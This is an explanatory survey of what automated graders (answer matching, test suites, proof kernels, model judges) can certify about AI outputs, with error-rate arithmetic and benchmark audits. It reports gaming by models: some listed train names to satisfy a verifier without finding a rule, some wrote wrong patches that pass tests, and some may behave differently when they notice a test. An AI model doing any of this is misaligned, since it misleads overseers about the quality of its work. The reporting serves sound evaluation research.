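# What automated graders can and cannot certify about AI model outputs

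## What is an automated grader, and what would it mean for one to certify an output?

An automated grader is a program that takes a task and an AI model's output and returns a verdict (pass or fail) or a score. Developers use graders to measure what a model can do, to choose which of several outputs to show a user, and to supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". Automated graders are appealing because models now write more than people can read.

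A grader certifies a claim about an output when its verdict, together with stated assumptions, establishes the claim. Most passing grades only make the claim more likely, and how much more likely depends on the grader and the model.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a grader as a function V(x, y) that maps a problem x and a solution y to 0 or 1. It also defines a second function, c(x, y), which equals 1 exactly when y is a correct solution to x. Anyone can run V as a program, but c usually can't be computed outside benchmarks with trusted answers. A grader errs wherever the two functions differ, and nothing in the definition requires V to resemble c. For example, *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation of its grading tools, describes a Python grader as a function `grade(sample, item)` that returns a number, and the placeholder it provides is a valid grader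 even though it returns 1.0 for every output.

### The families of graders

Answer matching is the simplest kind of automated grading. The grader extracts the final answer from the output and compares it with a stored reference. OpenAI's string check returns 1 if the two agree character for character, which works well for the name of a city but less well for numbers. Anthropic's engineering article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that penalised the answer 96.12 when the reference was 96.124991….

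Tests suit outputs that can be run, such as code. If a model has repaired a login page, the grader can try to log in with an empty password and check that the login fails. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, likewise uses tests, and accepts a repair only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do.

State checks suit agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. For example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight. The grader ignores this claim and queries the airline's database for a reservation.

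In proof checking, the output is a mathematical argument written in a formal language such as Lean. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules. For the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, the kernel accepts any valid proof, including a new one, and rejects any proof with a gap.

Learned predictors are graders trained on examples, with no hand-written rule for the verdict. They include safety classifiers, reward models (which predict how highly people would rate an output) and language models that act as judges. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a language model checks a customer-service conversation against the criterion "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration", which a string comparison could not do.

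Practitioners usually cut this territory differently, by what does the judging. Anthropic divides graders into code-based, model-based and human. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it breaks on valid answers in a form its author did not foresee. Models cope with open-ended text, but may return different verdicts on the same output and need calibration against people. Human experts set the standard and are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends code where possible and models where necessary, and OpenAI likewise suggests a language-model judge "when code falls short". (OpenAI has been retiring the product around this advice; OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform. The designs are common to the whole field.)

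Code graders and model graders overlap. One of OpenAI's text-similarity graders, for instance, looks like an ordinary formula but compares numerical representations computed by a neural network. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts graders by what they compare an output with, and groups Lean proofs with unit tests because both involve executing the output. It also found that whether a grader errs toward passing or failing outputs depends less on its family than on what it checks and who built it. To decide what a pass establishes, it is probably more useful to ask what a grader compares the output with than whether it is code or a model. For example, a Python script and a language model that rely on the same wrong answer key will both reject the right answer.

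### Error rates, soundness and completeness

A grader can err by accepting a wrong output, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Neither rate is the probability that an accepted output is wrong.

A grader's false-positive and false-negative rates are often combined into one number, the discrimination index J, which statisticians know as Youden's index. J equals one minus the sum of the two rates. In *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a J of 1 means a perfect grader, 0 means an uninformative one, and a negative J means the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The placeholder that returns 1.0 for everything never rejects a right answer but accepts every wrong one, so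 its J is 0, the same as a coin toss.

In the study of programs, a grader is called sound if it accepts nothing wrong and complete if it accepts everything right. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer points out in *Soundness and Completeness* that either property is trivial to get alone, because a grader that rejects every case is sound and one that accepts every case is complete. Achieving both is harder, and for most interesting questions about the behaviour of programs, no grader can do so in every case.

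Meyer also explains that people who use these words often misunderstand each other because the meaning depends on which cases count as desirable. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that some piece of a program can never run. If the tool advises programmers on style, it is incomplete because it has raised a false alarm, but if it automatically deletes useless code, it is unsound because it will delete something useful. "Positive" and "negative" swap in the same way between a program that looks for good outputs and one that looks for bad ones.

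Certification depends on soundness. If a grader is sound, a pass establishes that the output is right, even if the model rarely succeeds. An incomplete grader rejects some correct outputs, which doesn't make its passes less reliable but is still a real problem. Meyer remarks that programmers stop using an analysis tool once its useful warnings are lost among irrelevant ones.

### What a pass is worth

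Most graders are not sound, so we need to know their precision, which is the share of accepted outputs that are right. Precision depends on the grader's two error rates and on how often the model is right overall.

Suppose a grader has a 10% false-positive rate and a 5% false-negative rate, which gives a respectable J of 0.85. It grades 1,000 outputs from a model that is right 30% of the time, then 1,000 outputs on harder tasks, where the model is right 2% of the time.

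| | Right 30% of the time | Right 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 300 | 20 |
| Right outputs accepted | 285 | 19 |
| Wrong outputs | 700 | 980 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 70 | 98 |
| Precision | 285 of 355, or 80% | 19 of 117, or 16% |

The grader is the same across the columns, but an output that passes is probably right on the easier tasks and probably wrong on the harder ones.

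*Odds Law* (2026) puts the same arithmetic in terms of odds, which makes it easier to remember. If p is the model's chance of being right, the odds are p/(1 − p), and a pass multiplies those odds by the rate at which the grader accepts right outputs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here the multiplier is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so odds of 3 to 7 become about 4 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 5.

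The multiplier shows that precision on the harder tasks depends much more on false positives than on false negatives. To raise precision to 95% with false negatives still at 5%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%. Eliminating false negatives instead would raise precision only from 16% to 17%. A grader's J alone is therefore not enough to tell how likely a passed output is to be correct. A grader with 1% false positives and 14% false negatives has the same J of 0.85, but its precision on the harder tasks is 64% rather than 16%.

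The base rate causes the same problem when a grader looks for rare bad outputs. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined language models that detect invented citations. If 2% of bibliography entries are invented, only 4.0% of the entries that GPT-5.1 flags are invented, so about 24 flags in 25 are false alarms. This implies that the model is only about twice as likely to flag an invented entry as a genuine one. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer invented entries but raised far fewer false alarms, and 9.3% of its flags were correct. In this setting, the graders' rejections are unreliable, but their acceptances are mostly right, largely because nearly every entry is genuine.

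A grader's error rates depend on which model produced the solutions and on the task. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models as both solvers and graders on nine benchmarks. Among the models with further training after the initial stage, better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or closely related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from unrelated models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) concludes that a grader must be measured again whenever the model under it changes. The same paper found that a language model was more lenient on patches for easy software issues than for hard ones, and that forecasts that allowed for this had half the error.

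Grading the same output again justifies multiplying the odds a second time only if the second grading makes its mistakes independently of the first. But a grader that misgrades a solution once tends to do so again. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the average ceiling on precision stayed at about 0.72 when the grader was called nine times instead of once.

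### From a pass to a conclusion

Even when a grader's error rates are known and small, a pass may not support what people conclude from it, because getting from the verdict to that conclusion usually takes several inferences. There are four, and a grader that is excellent at one may be no help with the next.

A specification states explicitly what an output must satisfy. A pass should mean that the output satisfies it, and the error rates measure how often that holds. One of OpenAI's string checks passes any output that contains the reference text, so if the reference is "Paris", it passes "The capital is not Paris". Proof kernels are strongest at this step from verdict to specification, because a kernel that works as designed accepts no invalid derivation.

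A grader can correctly check a program against a specification and still approve a program the user did not want, because the specification may not match the user's intention. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number. Another expects 1, 3, 4, with the 2 removed entirely because it occurred twice. Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade repeats. An empty list satisfies both conditions, so a program that always returned one could have been proved correct.

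The gap can also cause a grader to fail good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution.

Improving a judge corrects wrong verdicts but does not fix a wrong specification, as Gupta and Joshi point out for rubrics and judges. They make a parallel point about Lean, whose kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement captures the intended problem. In Lahiri's view, the user is the only authority on a specification. He therefore surveys a remedy that consults the user. A system called TiCoder finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to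 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it did address the gap between the specification and what the user intended.

When the output is something that itself takes inputs, such as a program, certifying it can require an inference from the inputs examined to all inputs. A test on the list 1, 2, 3 passes under both readings of "remove duplicates", because the list has no duplicates. More tests cover more inputs but not all of them, since even a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs. Lahiri distinguishes tests, which cover finitely many inputs, from checks that run inside the finished program and catch violations as they happen, and from proofs, which cover every input the specification allows. If the examined cases are a fair sample of a larger population, they also support an estimate of the failure rate, with an error bar. NIST, the US standards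 institute, used data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a more careful statistical model can often tighten that error bar. Such an estimate cannot rule out a particular failure, and it is no longer justified if the inputs in use come from a different source, such as an attacker.

One passing output is very little evidence that the model's next attempt will pass, because models vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. The chance that three attempts all succeed is about 42%, and by the same arithmetic the chance for ten is under 6%. Conditions may also change between attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model may notice this without mentioning it.

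Grading every output before anyone relies on it avoids this last inference, because people then need to trust only the grader, not the model. Lu and colleagues analyse the version in which the model keeps trying until the grader accepts an answer. In the long run, the share of accepted answers that are right equals the grader's precision, so with the numbers in the table, a model that was right 30% of the time delivers right answers 80% of the time. This works for a theorem or a database query, but much less well for an agent whose actions take effect before any grader has seen them.

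### Correctness, quality and safety

People want graders to certify that an output is correct, that it is good, or that the output or the model is safe. These claims differ mainly in whether they have a specification that a program can read.

Correctness can often be stated as a condition that a program can evaluate directly, such as "this list is in ascending order", "this derivation proves this statement" or "a reservation exists in this table". Certification is possible in these cases, and the main remaining concern is whether the specification matches the intention. But not every question of correctness is like this. Anthropic notes that what counts as correct in a research report depends on its purpose, and that a market scan and a scientific report need different standards.

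Usually, only a reader can judge whether an output meets a specification for quality. A rubric may list "Resolution was clearly explained" as a criterion, but no rule of code decides whether an explanation is clear. A learned predictor can return a verdict, which supports a prediction that a human reviewer would agree, with whatever accuracy someone has measured. The Network therefore asks evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Anthropic's test for a well-made task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If they would not, the function c has no settled value, so "false positive" has no definite meaning. The Network also warns that deciding to automate pulls evaluators towards qualities that are "readily machine-scoreable" and away from the ones they set out to measure.

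Some safety requirements can be checked as directly as whether a list is sorted. Anthropic's sketch of a refund agent includes checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, and a program can confirm all of these from the record of the agent's actions. "The model will not help anyone do serious harm" is a different kind of requirement, because it depends on what people later do with the output, covers inputs nobody has written yet, and concerns the model as a whole. The refund agent could pass every code check and still send $80 to a thief who used somebody else's details.

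## How reliable is comparing an answer with a reference answer?

A grader that compares answers with a stored key seldom passes an answer that differs from the key in substance, but it often fails one that differs only in form. It cannot determine whether an answer is true. It extracts the final answer, usually normalises it by rewriting it in a standard form, and then compares it with the key, and any of these steps can fail.

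### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

Suppose the key is 1/2 and a model ends its solution with "so the probability is 0.5."

Many graders look for the answer only inside the `\boxed{}` command of LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use to write mathematics. If the model puts its answer in an ordinary sentence, these graders find nothing to compare. Other graders take the last number in the text, so if the model ends with a remark about part 2 of the question, they extract the 2 instead of the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH by up to 10 points.

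Normalisation removes differences that should not matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and the full stop after "0.5". If the full stop stays, the next step may not parse the answer as a number. But normalisation can remove too much. A rule that deletes commas so that 1,000 matches 1000 will also turn the pair "1,3" into 13.

A grader can test equivalence in several ways. A string test compares characters, so it rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. Numeric and symbolic tests both accept it. A numeric test evaluates the two expressions and checks whether they differ by less than some tolerance, while a symbolic test uses computer algebra to check whether their difference simplifies to zero.

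Rounded decimals are harder to grade. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer is 600/7, or 85.714285…, and the model answers 85.71. The string test and an exact symbolic test both reject this answer, because 85.71 does not equal 600/7. A numeric test with a tolerance of one part in 10,000 accepts 85.71 but rejects 85.7. Whether 85.7 should pass depends on the precision the question requires, which a fixed tolerance does not take into account.

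Tolerances can also let wrong answers through. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a grader with this same tolerance on answers that were off by one. The grader rejected all of them when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when the key was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then at most one part in 10,000. But if a question asks for the number of ways to seat some guests and the correct count is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 is wrong.

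### How often right answers fail

Measuring false negatives requires knowing which answers are right. Xin started with 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore an error, and no human judge is needed to identify it. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of widely used graders, two of which were different settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library.

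| Grader | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic test | 87.3% | No verdict returned |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the default setting, spaces and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, accounted for 93% of the failures. For example, this setting accepts the LaTeX for one half but rejects the same LaTeX followed by a full stop.

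Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the table does not rank the graders. For example, the string normaliser at the top rejected every unreduced fraction, but this did not count against it. The error rates also differ from those a user would see, because models produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. The audit does show that a benchmark score depends on the grader's settings, which papers rarely report. In 2025 Hugging Face announced in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* that it had replaced the broken mathematics grading on its public leaderboard with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted.

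Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on error rates for answers that models actually write, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses, and had the language model GPT-4o label whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a general-science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o. On responses from one of the stronger models, at least 99% of the answers that three rule-based graders accepted agreed with the reference answer. But the graders accepted only 78% to 95% of the answers that agreed, depending on the grader and dataset. On the general-science questions, whose answers are more varied, they accepted only 35% to 58%.

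Xu and colleagues studied answers that a popular rule-based grader had rejected. They had a small model answer each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times and kept the 226,000 answers that the grader had rejected despite finding a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed each one, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases (38.5%). The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct.

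The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the grader rejected, and it would be roughly 10% if most of the other 770,000 or so answers passed. That would be close to the 10.4% Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based grader on MATH-500, where it accepted no wrong answers.

These graders tend to err by rejecting right answers, because a right answer can take many forms and the key records only one. An answer passes only if some rule matches it to the key, and nobody can write a rule for every form. Huang and colleagues show a grader rejecting 45° when the key was π/4, and rejecting n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the key was the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. A wrong answer passes only if a rule is too loose or the answer happens to match the key.

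Looser rules only partly solve the problem, because what counts as equivalent depends on the question. Xu and colleagues accept x¹ and x² when the reference answer is x₁ and x₂. This is harmless if the symbols only label two solutions, but not if x² means x squared. A language model given the question can often tell which meaning applies, though it makes errors of its own.

Base rates affect rejections as well as passes, so the same false-negative rate distorts results more as models improve. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. About 4% of the answers it rejects are actually right if the model is right 30% of the time, but this rises to about 66% if the model is right 95% of the time.

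Most apparent model failures on some physics benchmarks seem to come from faulty grading, questions or reference answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent failures on six benchmarks. The model was at fault in 19 of them. In 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 194 the question or the reference answer was defective. Nearly all the grader errors came from the two benchmarks with purely rule-based graders. One of these, PHYBench, gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

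These proportions don't describe the benchmarks as a whole, because on four of the six, the physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and defective questions are concentrated there. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the researchers changed the grader and dropped 13 flawed questions out of 100. The model also moved from last of three to first by a narrow margin, though it may have benefited because it had failed all the dropped questions.

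### Wrong answer keys

Better matching cannot make up for a wrong reference answer. If 4% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, gives about this ceiling for the benchmark ArabicMMLU. A model that scores higher must have matched some wrong reference answers, perhaps by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them or by memorising the benchmark.

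In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues measured the effect fairly cleanly. They changed only the questions and answer keys in CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, also contains faulty items. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One faulty item described a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it, and asked how often the target accepts when the two models are identical. The reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware rounding makes the two copies differ slightly, but in theory the answer is exactly 1. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the team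 had changed the question or the reference answer. Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect grading, so the share of wrong reference answers is much smaller than that count might suggest. The team also used models' answers to help find and repair faulty items, which may have biased the revised reference answers somewhat towards the answers models give.

Other benchmarks are more reliable. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 reference answers, and a second reviewer was instructed to defend them. Objections to 125 of them survived that defense, some because the reference answer was wrong and others because it was outdated or a second answer was equally defensible. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order of the twelve models almost unchanged.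 Comparisons between models can therefore be reliable even when their scores are too low.

Audits of this kind mostly start from answers that were marked wrong, so they find keys that reject correct answers but tend to miss keys that accept wrong ones. The audit in *Jais 3* examined every item that at least one of several strong models had missed, and *Jais 3* acknowledges that it could not detect defects in items where every model was marked correct. The 99% precision in Huang and colleagues' study doesn't account for keys that accept wrong answers either, because GPT-4o was judging agreement with the key.

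### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even if the reference answer is correct, a match is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples of flawed solutions that end with the correct answer. One problem asks for m + n, and a correct derivation gives 9 + 20 while an incorrect one gives 7 + 22, so both total 29. In another, the model writes a wrong equation whose solution is −827, then states the correct answer, 73, on the next line.

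Correct answers with flawed reasoning can be common. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports on 146 olympiad-style problems, of which models answered 117 correctly. Human checkers found sound reasoning behind only about half of those correct answers. In one group of 31 problems, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 solutions by three small models and judged the reasoning flawed in 50% to 69% of the correct ones, depending on the model. These percentages also depend on the cut-off used for the reasoning score. Both results come from older or smaller models, and the rate for current ones could be quite different.

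If someone needs only the number 29, it doesn't matter how the model found it. But a match with the reference answer isn't enough to tell whether the model can solve the next problem.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models matched the reference labels without finding the rule they were asked for. Each task describes a set of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Since a correct rule can be written in many ways, the grader runs the submitted rule and compares the labels it produces with the reference labels. Instead of a rule, some models wrote `eastbound(train0)`, `eastbound(train1)` and so on, which reproduces every label without explaining any of them. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but only named particular cars.

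To catch submissions that list names instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and ran each submission again. A real rule, such as one about red cars, still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails. On the 250 hardest tasks, OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano submitted such a list 184 times and found a working rule for about 3%, so the original grader would have given it a score of about 77%. The larger GPT-5 used the shortcut on only one of those tasks.

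The researchers believed that some of the models had not been trained with reinforcement learning against automated graders. None of these took the shortcut, but neither did some of the models that had been trained this way. For more direct evidence, the researchers trained two copies of a model that differed only in the grader. A widening gap between the pass rates on the original and renamed checks appeared only in the copy trained against the original grader. All of this evidence comes from one family of puzzles, so it is unclear how often models take such shortcuts on other tasks.

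The renaming test also compares answers with reference labels. It works better because a list of memorised labels can no longer match them, although a rule that fits these trains by coincidence still could.

A match certifies that the extracted answer agrees with the answer key under the grader's rules for equivalence. It shows that the answer is true only if the key is correct and the rules are not too loose. Showing that the model can solve problems of this kind takes evidence beyond the final answer. Xin recommends that anyone reporting a score name the grader, its version and its settings. The version of the key belongs on that list too.

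## What does passing a test suite show?

A test runs a program on an input chosen in advance and checks the result. If the test itself is correct, a failure proves that the program is wrong, but a pass shows only that the program gave the right result on that input. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that the tests in widely used coding benchmarks accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. How often this happens is still unclear, partly because the auditors disagree about what counts as wrong.

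### How tests grade code

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors, which build tasks from the history of open-source projects. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported and a developer fixed with a change to the code, called a patch. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that the model's patch must pass. The "fail-to-pass" tests check whether it fixes the problem, and the "pass-to-pass" tests, which the old code already passes, check whether it breaks something else. The developer's patch is the reference solution.

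A test is valid if every program that meets the specification passes it. One failure on a valid test is therefore enough to certify that a program doesn't meet the specification, provided that the test ran properly.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests check that it returns 5 for the pair (2, 5) and 9 for the pair (1, 9). A program that always returns the second number passes both. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all.

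Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The faulty program above has a single line, and both tests run it, so line coverage is 100%. The program's behaviour is still mostly untested, because a line can give the right result on one input and the wrong one on another.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the web framework Django. The patch had to give another program a database password through a setting that accepts only text, so the reference solution first converts the password to text. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so twenty-five patches that left out the conversion passed, even though the tests ran the faulty line.

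*SWE-ABS* also measured how much line coverage helps. The researchers had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised the number only to 198. The researchers then used mutation testing, which checks whether tests detect faults planted in a program. They had a model write plausible but faulty patches and added tests to catch the ones that passed, which raised the number to 251.

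Whoever writes a test must know the right result. This difficulty is called the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is right, and Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed it in 2015. The problem is trivial for a program that returns the larger of two numbers but hard for a simulation whose answer nobody knows in advance. When a benchmark has a reference solution, an auditor can get around the problem by running the reference and the model's patch on the same new input and comparing the results.

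This comparison has a weakness: a patch can differ from the reference solution and still be correct. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with three nested sets of behaviours, B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G). B(T) is what the tests check, B(P) is what the task requires, and B(G) is everything the reference solution does. A wrong patch that passes the tests must go wrong in B(P) but outside B(T). But the reference also does things that the task leaves open, such as using a particular wording for an error message. These lie in B(G) but outside B(P), and a patch that differs from the reference only there is a legitimate alternative.

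### Wrong code that passes

HumanEval is a collection of short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In an early demonstration in 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded its tests about eighty-fold, partly by altering existing inputs, for example by repeating or removing an item in a list. Some code that had passed the original tests failed the expanded ones.

Real projects are harder to test because a fix can touch several files. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and looked for accepted patches that behaved differently from the reference patch. Two of the researchers then reviewed each discrepancy. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its inputs x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values, so a patch that raised an error when only x had missing values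 still passed.

Two versions of SWE-bench had counted 345 wrong patches as passes, partly because the tests were weak and partly because the program that reads the test logs had misread many of them, once recording the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and the corrected log reader exposed 79.

*UTBoost* could examine only tasks that some agent had already solved, and it relied on a single model to write the tests. *SWE-ABS* compared its own tests with UTBoost's on the same 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 patches (1%), while the new tests rejected 2,184 (20%). Under the new tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. Some of the new tests were too strict, and the researchers had to correct them on 53 of the 500 tasks. Excluding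 those tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15%.

Yao and colleagues check each patch individually. An AI agent lists the task's requirements, looks for ones the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A new test counts against the patch only if the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second agent confirms from the task's wording alone that the tested behaviour is required. By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches (34.4%) were wrong. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on its harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid inheriting weak ones. These are shares of accepted patches, so they measure precision, which would be about 66% overall, rather than the false-positive rate.

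Another audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), reached a very different figure for DeepSWE. It examined 1,344 accepted patches from five high-scoring models and confirmed only 12 as wrong.

| Benchmark | Audit | Accepted patches examined | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | *UTBoost* tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | *SWE-ABS* tests | 11,041 | 19.8% |
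| SWE-bench Verified | Yao and colleagues | 805 | 7.6% |
| DeepSWE | Yao and colleagues | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| DeepSWE | Rajan | 1,344 | 0.9% |

The two DeepSWE audits may agree more than the table suggests. Rajan found that 542 of the 1,344 patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models reviewed these differences and agreed that only 47 were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12, dismissed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan regards the 12 confirmed cases, 0.9% of all the patches, as a lower bound. Most of the gap between the audits therefore probably comes from how the auditors judged differences rather than how many they found, although they also examined different patches. Models made the final judgements in both audits, so human review of a sample would help show which figure is closer to the truth.

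Rajan's main subject is training data, where a wrong patch that passes does more harm because the model learns from it. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 examples that were kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the reference, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the task describes. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, though the figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews count. One wrong patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, and another removed security checks, which ordinary tests seldom cover. The share of patches judged wrong was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third.

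Rajan also asked models to write wrong patches on purpose for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Because the models were trying to write wrong patches, these figures don't measure how often honest attempts go wrong. The tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the models saw part of the reference solution. Sonnet 5.5's figure falls to 32.0% without that help. With it, the figure is 21.8% if only differences on inputs mentioned in the task are counted.

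An earlier version of the same audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it counted every passing patch as an exploit. On three of the 14 tasks concerned, the only patches that passed were the reference fix itself. When the correct fix is short, a model searching for the easiest way to pass the tests may write that fix.

### Right code that fails

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, gives an example involving Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code giving the kind of value a variable holds, and the task asks for a diagram that shows them. The developer who originally fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the task never mentions it. If a model's patch draws the diagrams correctly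 but has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before the tests check any diagrams, so the failure doesn't show whether the fix works.

OpenAI found such over-specific tests in 35.5% of the tasks it audited. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. In one of these, the developer had fixed three problems in a mathematical function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Including a few tasks with other defects, 59.4% of the audited tasks were flawed.

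The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks are likely to be more common in that group than in the full set of 500. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the full set, and did not examine the other 362 tasks in this audit.

Wrongful rejection looks rarer in audits that did not single out the hardest tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked the maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. The sample is too small to give a precise rate.

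OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some reference solutions from memory. Such recall can help a model pass the faulty tests, because a project's history can supply details that a task never states. For example, one Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled while working on the task that the parameter was added around Django 4.1.

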